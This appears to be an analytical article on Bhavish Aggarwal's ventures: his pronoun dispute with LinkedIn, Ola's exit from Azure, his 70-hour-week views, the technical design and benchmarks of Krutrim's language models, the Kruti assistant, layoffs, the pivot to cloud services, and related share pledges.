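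He also announced that Ola would move all its computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to Krutrim's AI cloud within a week. Krutrim's cloud rents out computing power and software for AI work. He offered a free year on it to any other developer who left Azure, as long as they did not go back.

### What his critics said

Some of the criticism was about respect. One user on X replied that honouring a person's pronouns was "basic human decency" and had nothing to do with ideology. Analytics India Magazine interviewed Ketty Avashia, a trans man and an executive at the bank Wells Fargo, for its article *Pronoun illness is Ola's problem, not India's rich culture*. Avashia had felt isolated when younger in a culture that did not accept people like him.

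A more practical objection was that the software's use of "they" may not have been political. English speakers have long used "they" for a person whose sex they don't know, and a program that summarises strangers' profiles will make fewer mistakes if it never guesses. *Indian taxi service Ola Cabs exits AWS and Microsoft Azure*, an article in the data-centre trade publication DCD, says that DCD asked LinkedIn whether the model was neutral simply for convenience, but doesn't report a reply.

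Rizwan (2024), in *Ola CEO's 'Pronoun Illness' Remark*, tested which pronouns other chatbots used. ChatGPT used "he" or "she" for well-known Indians and for invented people with conventionally male or female names, and "they" for invented people with neutral names. Google's Gemini assigned a gender even to people with neutral names, while Snapchat's chatbot was inconsistent. Krutrim's chatbot also used "he" or "she" for public figures, but for a neutral name it either avoided pronouns or used "they".

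The test showed that LinkedIn's tool was unusual in using "they" for a man as well known as Aggarwal, so he had some reason to notice. But his own company's product also used "they" when it lacked information, which makes a neutral default the more likely explanation.

Aggarwal answered that India did not need lessons in inclusion. According to Mukesh (2024), in *Indian Values Vs Western 'Wokeness'*, he pointed to the nearly 5,000 women at Ola Electric's factory and to the place of transgender people in the traditions of Ayodhya, a Hindu holy city. He wrote that he was "not against global tech companies" and that the matter was "not about Ola". As an employer, he also thought that Western diversity policies fed an "entitlement mindset" at work.

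None of that deals with the neutral default. His complaint about the removals was stronger. A foreign company had deleted a customer's criticism of its own product, the second time without telling him, and people who disagree with him about pronouns could still find that troubling. But his first remedy, moving Ola's computing off Azure, didn't quite fit the complaint, because it had no effect on what LinkedIn could delete. He also made his case on X, another American platform.

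### The business side of leaving Azure

Ola had been an Azure customer since at least 2017. It finished leaving Azure by 22 May, eleven days after the announcement, and Aggarwal said that more than 2,500 developers had taken up the free year. At the end of May the Economic Times reported that Ola would leave Amazon's cloud as well. According to DCD, Aggarwal said that leaving Azure had cost $6,000 to $30,000 a day in lost revenue and that he expected leaving Amazon to cost $36,000 to $48,000 a day. He appears to have deleted the post with those figures.

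Ola bore the losses, while Krutrim, which was just opening its cloud to the public, gained a large customer. Aggarwal ran both companies, so a decision that looked like a personal sacrifice ("putting my money where my mouth is") also shifted spending from one of his businesses to another. Two months later he told ANI that all three of his companies had a huge need for computing. His anger may still have been sincere, but he would have had a commercial reason to move even if LinkedIn's tool had referred to him as "he". The arrangement lasted. Outlook Business found at the turn of 2026 that Krutrim's cloud had no significant outside customers and earned much of its revenue from the Ola group, which suggests that few of the 2,500 developers became large paying customers.

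It is less clear how independent the new cloud was. During the dispute, a user on X asked Krutrim's chatbot where it ran, and its answer listed Azure, Google and Amazon alongside Krutrim's own cloud. When it was asked again two days later, its answer was that Microsoft had developed it. Chatbots often give false answers to such questions, so this proves little about the servers, but it was embarrassing because Aggarwal was selling the product as a way to stop depending on Microsoft.

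### The 70-hour week

In July 2024 Aggarwal said on a podcast that he was "fully in sync" with Narayana Murthy, a founder of the IT company Infosys, who had urged young Indians in 2023 to work 70 hours a week. He thinks India needs a stronger work ethic to become a global leader. According to People Matters' *Why Ola CEO Bhavish Aggarwal supports Narayan Murthy's 70-hour work-week idea*, he regards work-life balance as a Western-influenced idea. He has described weekends off in the same way.

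Doctors objected quickly. Business Standard's *Ola CEO endorses 70-hour work week, top neurologist warns of severe illness* (2024) reports that Sudhir Kumar, a neurologist in Hyderabad, wrote that long hours were associated with "multiple serious diseases and even premature death". Achal Bhagat, a psychiatrist in Delhi, told The New Indian in *Doctor, youth slams Ola CEO for his 70-hour work week call* that many studies connect overwork with heart and circulatory disease, particularly above 55 hours a week. Stressed people may also turn to drink or drugs and neglect check-ups. These are associations, and people who work 70 hours differ from others in ways that affect their health. But Aggarwal's remark about the West doesn't answer the doctors' objections, because where an idea came from doesn't affect whether overwork harms the heart.

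He argued in much the same way about pronouns, weekends and foreign data centres. He traced each to the West and asked why India should follow, though many Indians had accepted it as normal. He had made similar arguments before Krutrim, complaining when Ola was competing with Uber that Indian start-ups faced an unfair field. He was also selective. He built Ola with American and Japanese money, had part of Krutrim's model team in San Francisco, and told ANI that California was a highly productive place. The customs he rejected tended to be ones that burdened his companies, such as paying Microsoft or giving employees two days off a week.

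## Krutrim from language models to cloud services

Aggarwal unveiled Krutrim's first language model in December 2023 without a technical account of it. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) provided one fourteen months later. Aggarwal appears in its acknowledgements but not in its author list, so the paper is evidence of what his company could do, not of his own research.

### The first model

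The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in 2 trillion tokens of text. Hundreds of billions of those tokens were in Indian languages, and most of the rest were presumably English. Indian-language text is scarce online, making up about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. The team concluded that each language needed both short and long passages, after having trouble teaching the model Hindi from short ones alone and Gujarati from long ones alone.

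The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It used byte pair encoding, which starts from small units such as single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, the joins produce English words and leave Hindi words in pieces. For example, a computer stores the greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) as six characters. A tokenizer trained on enough Hindi can treat it as one token. A tokenizer that includes the characters but no Hindi joins needs six tokens, and one without the characters has to spell the word out in 18 bytes. A model runs once for every token it writes, so a six-token greeting takes about six times as much computation to produce as a one-token greeting. It also takes up six times as much of the text the model can handle at once, which was 4,096 tokens for Krutrim's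 model.

Two other design choices concern attention, the step that calculates how much each earlier token should influence the next. The model compares a "query" for the current token with a stored "key" for each earlier one, and a closer match gives that earlier token's stored "value" more weight. Krutrim's model runs 48 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel in each of its 32 layers. Storing separate keys and values for every head would take a lot of memory, so the team used grouped-query attention, in which six heads share one set of keys and values. If each number takes two bytes, this cuts the memory needed to store them for 4,096 tokens from about 2.4 gigabytes to 0.4, so a server can answer more people at once.

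For word order the team used a method called ALiBi, which lowers the score of a match in proportion to distance. If $q_i$ is the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ the key at an earlier position $j$, the score is

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m(i-j)$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors (96 here) and $m$ is a fixed number that differs from head to head. Heads with a large $m$ give weight mainly to nearby words, while heads with a small one reach further back. The same rule applies at any distance, which helps the model handle texts longer than those it trained on. Other researchers had invented both techniques. Krutrim's own contribution was the data and the tokenizer.

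Training the model took about 10²³ arithmetic operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, that is roughly 70,000 hours on one chip, or a few hundred thousand dollars in rent, excluding failed runs, data and salaries. A company could therefore train a foundation model on a small budget. But Altman's comments were about competing with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 took about 200 times as many operations to train, according to outside estimates.

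### How well it did

The fairest comparison is with the chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Krutrim's model scored higher on 10 of 16 English tests and averaged 0.569 against 0.552. It led by 0.51 to 0.47 on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge. It lost narrowly on five of the other six tests, but in simple arithmetic it scored 0.06 to Llama 2's 0.16.

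That is a respectable result for a first attempt, but Llama 2 was already dated. Kallappa and colleagues left out the newer Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, partly because training them had taken much more computing power. Leaving them out is sensible when judging a training method, but a customer choosing a model has no reason to do so.

The leads were larger in Indian languages, but the evidence is weaker. The model correctly labeled text as positive or negative 94 to 97% of the time in eight languages. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, matched it in Hindi but scored only 50% in Bengali and 51% in Tamil, about what guessing would give. The paraphrasing comparison is unusable because GPT-3.5's scores in all seven languages are identical to its translation scores, almost certainly through a copying mistake. Another test asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, but the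 team measured how closely the model's wording resembled the right answer, so a wrong choice could still earn a high score.

The model also seems to have reasoned better in English than in the languages it was built for. It solved 54% of a set of multiple-choice maths problems, but only 40 to 43% when the researchers translated the answer options into Indian languages.

False statements were a more pressing problem for a public chatbot. An early version made up facts in about a third of its answers to factual questions. The team connected the model to web search and trained it to answer only from the pages it found, and to decline if they held no answer. By the company's own scoring, accuracy rose from 69% at launch to 79%, while the error rate fell from 19% to 7%. Its accuracy on these questions was then close to that of two unnamed competing search chatbots, which were right 81% and 77%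 of the time and wrong 19% and 6% of the time.

### The second model, the open releases and the chips

In February 2025 Krutrim released its models for anyone to download and added a second language model, Krutrim-2. It had 12 billion parameters and used the architecture of Mistral NeMo, which the French company Mistral had developed with Nvidia. Krutrim released models for images, speech and translation at the same time. Aggarwal conceded that Krutrim was still nowhere near global standards, but thought it had made good progress in one year.

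Few developers used Krutrim's free models. At the turn of 2026, Outlook Business found that the models were getting around a thousand downloads a month, while popular ones got millions. Krutrim had released them at a bad time, two weeks after DeepSeek released a far stronger model that was also free.

Krutrim made less progress on chips than on language models. In August 2024 Aggarwal announced a family of processors, starting with an AI chip called Bodhi 1 that was due in 2026. The schedule slipped after much of the chip team quit. Two of the senior people who left had come from Intel, one after more than twenty years there and the other after ten, and each stayed at Krutrim for about a year.

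### Kruti and the changes of plan

Krutrim's main attempt to reach ordinary users was Kruti, an assistant it launched in June 2025. Kruti was free, worked in 13 Indian languages, and could generate images and read its answers aloud. It ran on the company's own Krutrim-2 model together with open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*.

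By 13 December 2025 Kruti had passed 100,000 downloads on Google's app store. The store reports downloads in broad bands, so the real number could have been several times higher, but ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India that September. Google and OpenAI were also offering free assistants that worked in Indian languages. Kruti's best chance of standing out was probably its link to services such as Ola's cabs.

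Former employees told Outlook Business that Aggarwal had wanted this kind of assistant about a year before the launch, one that would book cabs, order food and pay bills. The team worked long hours for 30 days to build it, but by the time it was ready he seemed to have lost interest. In early 2025 he became fascinated by Perplexity, an American search engine that answers questions with AI, and wanted something similar. Staff who had been collecting data and training models had to switch to building it. One former executive pointed out that such a product mostly needs engineers who can connect existing models, whereas Krutrim had hired a research organisation.

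Other complaints concern deadlines and turnover. A senior cloud executive left because Aggarwal wanted to achieve in six months what, by the executive's estimate, had taken Amazon's cloud about 25 years. About a dozen senior people quit. Engineers kept poor records. New arrivals spent weeks finding out which internal software interfaces still worked, and they sometimes rebuilt what an earlier team had finished.

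Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and people who leave a company unhappily are not neutral, but their account is detailed and fits what outsiders could see. It also fits Aggarwal's record at Ola Cabs, which went in and out of food delivery several times. Closing a food-delivery service costs money, but a company can open another fairly quickly. When a model team breaks up, the company loses much of what the team learned from its failed experiments, which is harder to replace.

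### Who paid for it

Outlook Business found no outside equity investment in Krutrim after its first $50 million. In early 2025, when staff were worried about cash, Aggarwal announced an investment of ₹2,000 crore (about $230 million), reportedly from his family office. He also promised that the company would raise ₹10,000 crore by the end of the year, but it had not done so when the magazine published its report. Industry insiders blamed the lack of a successful product at a time when investors could back AI start-ups that went from no revenue to $100 million within a year.

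Aggarwal borrowed instead, and during 2025 he pledged part of his stake in Ola Electric as security for Krutrim's debt. In a share pledge, the owner keeps the shares, but the lender may take them if the debt goes unpaid. The lender can also ask for more shares or cash if the share price falls, and Ola Electric's was falling.

He cleared these pledges in December 2025 by selling roughly 2% of Ola Electric on the open market. The sale raised about ₹320 crore, at less than half the 2024 IPO price. He used the money to repay a loan of about ₹260 crore, which released the pledged shares, nearly 4% of the company. He had put his own wealth at risk for Krutrim and lost some of it. Ola Electric's other shareholders, who had not chosen to invest in an AI company, saw their chairman sell shares in a weak market partly because of Krutrim.

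### The retreat from models and chips

The job cuts began in June 2025, the month of Kruti's launch, and fell most heavily on the linguists who prepared Indian-language data. The main accounts are Inc42's *Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees In Fresh Job Cuts*, Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs* and HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026). All three draw on reporting by the Economic Times.

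| Date | Jobs cut | Staff affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "over a dozen" (Inc42) or "dozens" (Outlook Business) | Not specified |
| July 2025 | More than 100 (Inc42) | Mostly linguists |
| September 2025 | About 50 (Outlook Business) | Linguists, including those working on Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi |
| Earlier in 2026 | No figure (HRKatha) | Sales and business operations |
| July 2026 | 20 to 25 (HRKatha) | Product and engineering |

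Outlook Business reported at the time of the September round that Krutrim had cut nearly 200 jobs so far that year. The size of the company is less certain. One Outlook Business article put the linguistics team alone at nearly 600 people, but a later one said that losing over 100 people had cut the workforce by almost a fifth, which implies a total of 500 to 600. Perhaps one count included temporary staff.

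After the September cuts, a spokesperson said the linguists had completed the current phase of their data project. That may well be true, but a company planning another generation of Indian-language models would probably have given them more work. In late 2025 Krutrim moved money and people into its cloud business and paused chip design, changes it later called a realignment.

Kruti went offline in mid-April 2026, ten months after its launch. Chaubey (2026), in *Ola Krutrim AI Assistant ‘Kruti’ Goes Offline Across Platforms, Raises Concerns*, reported on 16 April that it was no longer available on the Apple and Google app stores or on the web. Ola's site displayed a message that the service was under maintenance and would return soon, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*.

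On 5 May 2026 Krutrim announced that it was now an AI cloud company. The announcement, carried in Analytics Insight's *Krutrim Announces Strategic Pivot to AI Cloud Services* (2026), mentions the pause in chip design but not the language models. Press reports, such as Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026), described the change as a move away from language models as well as chip design. The linguists and Kruti are gone, so that reading is hard to dispute.

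Sarvam, another Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, kept building models. It had begun more cheaply, by adapting Llama 2 to Hindi, and in April 2025 the Indian government chose it to develop a national language model with subsidised computing power. In February 2026 it presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, far larger than either of Krutrim's. AI Tech Connect, a trade website, reports that its latest funding round was around $350 million, seven times Krutrim's only equity round. Sarvam has not published its revenue, so it may still prove to be the worse business. But its progress suggests that Indian models could attract money and public support in these years, and that Krutrim was at least partly responsible for its own difficulties. Sarvam also had a narrower task, since it was not trying to design chips and compete with Amazon's cloud as well.

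### Is the cloud business real?

For FY26, Krutrim reported revenue of about ₹300 crore, three times the previous year's, and its first annual profit, with an after-tax margin of more than 10%. That implies a profit of ₹30 crore or a little more. The company said it had over 25 large customers, including telecom companies, banks and healthcare firms, and that outside customers had committed to using most of its capacity in GPUs, the chips that do AI calculations. It also said it no longer needed money from investors or its founder.

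If those figures hold up, narrowing the business to cloud services was a good decision. Renting out computers is less glamorous than making an Indian ChatGPT, but customers pay for it from the first month. Part of the profit, however, must come from no longer paying chip designers and linguists. The profit is a sign that Krutrim brought its costs under control, but only weak evidence that its cloud can beat Amazon's, Microsoft's or Reliance's.

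It is unclear how much of the revenue came from Ola companies, because Krutrim named none of its 25 customers and did not break the revenue down. Outlook Business found no significant outside customers when the financial year was about three quarters over. Unless new clients spent heavily between January and March, most of the ₹300 crore probably came from within the group. The claim about GPU capacity could still be true, because it concerns what customers had committed to by May, not what they had paid for by March.

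Ola Electric's *Submission of Audited Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) confirms that Ola Electric bought services from Krutrim, which it lists as a related party, and describes the terms of such dealings as equivalent to those between independent companies. There is no sign that the prices were unfair. But if Ola companies provided, say, ₹200 crore of Krutrim's revenue, a price 15% lower would have wiped out Krutrim's entire profit, so the profit means little until outside customers provide a larger share of revenue. Ola Electric also can't support much growth at Krutrim, because its own revenue halved in FY26, to about ₹2,253 crore according to Zerodha, an Indian brokerage.

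Krutrim's claim to independence has also weakened. The May announcement describes a cloud "built entirely in-house" and running "without external dependencies". Yet in August 2025 Cloudera, an American software company, had announced a partnership with Krutrim and said the Ola group was already running essential work on their combined system. Krutrim trained its first model on Nvidia's chips, and it has paused work on its own chips, the only part of Aggarwal's plan that could have replaced them. Krutrim can still keep customers' data in India under Indian management, which some banks and public bodies may value, but this is a smaller aim than the one Aggarwal set out in 2023.

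### The pledge of October 2026

Five months after Krutrim declared itself self-funding, it was involved in another share pledge. According to Business Standard's *Bhavish Aggarwal backs Ola Electric rights issue with own 4.32% stake* (2026), Aggarwal pledged 20 crore (200 million) Ola Electric shares as security for debentures issued by Krutrim Data Centre. These debentures are tradable loans that cannot be converted into shares. Ola Electric said the pledge was "solely to fund his subscription" to its rights issue, and that he had no other shares under pledge and was not selling any.

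The debt formally belongs to a Krutrim company and is secured by Aggarwal's personal stake in Ola Electric. It looks odd for a data-centre company to borrow so that its founder can buy shares in a scooter company. Presumably Krutrim Data Centre raised the cash and passed it on to him, though neither the filing nor the statement, as reported, explains that step.

The figures are consistent with the company's explanation but don't prove it. At roughly ₹30 a share, near the market price that month, the pledged shares were worth about ₹600 crore. Aggarwal directly held 26.5% of the company, so his part of a ₹1,000 crore issue would be about ₹265 crore, and he did not have to pay it all at once. Lenders often require security worth at least twice the loan when a share price is this volatile, so the difference between the two amounts is not evidence that Krutrim kept some of the money. If the price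 fell to Kotak's target of ₹18, the pledged shares would still be worth ₹360 crore, enough to cover his whole subscription but perhaps not a larger loan.
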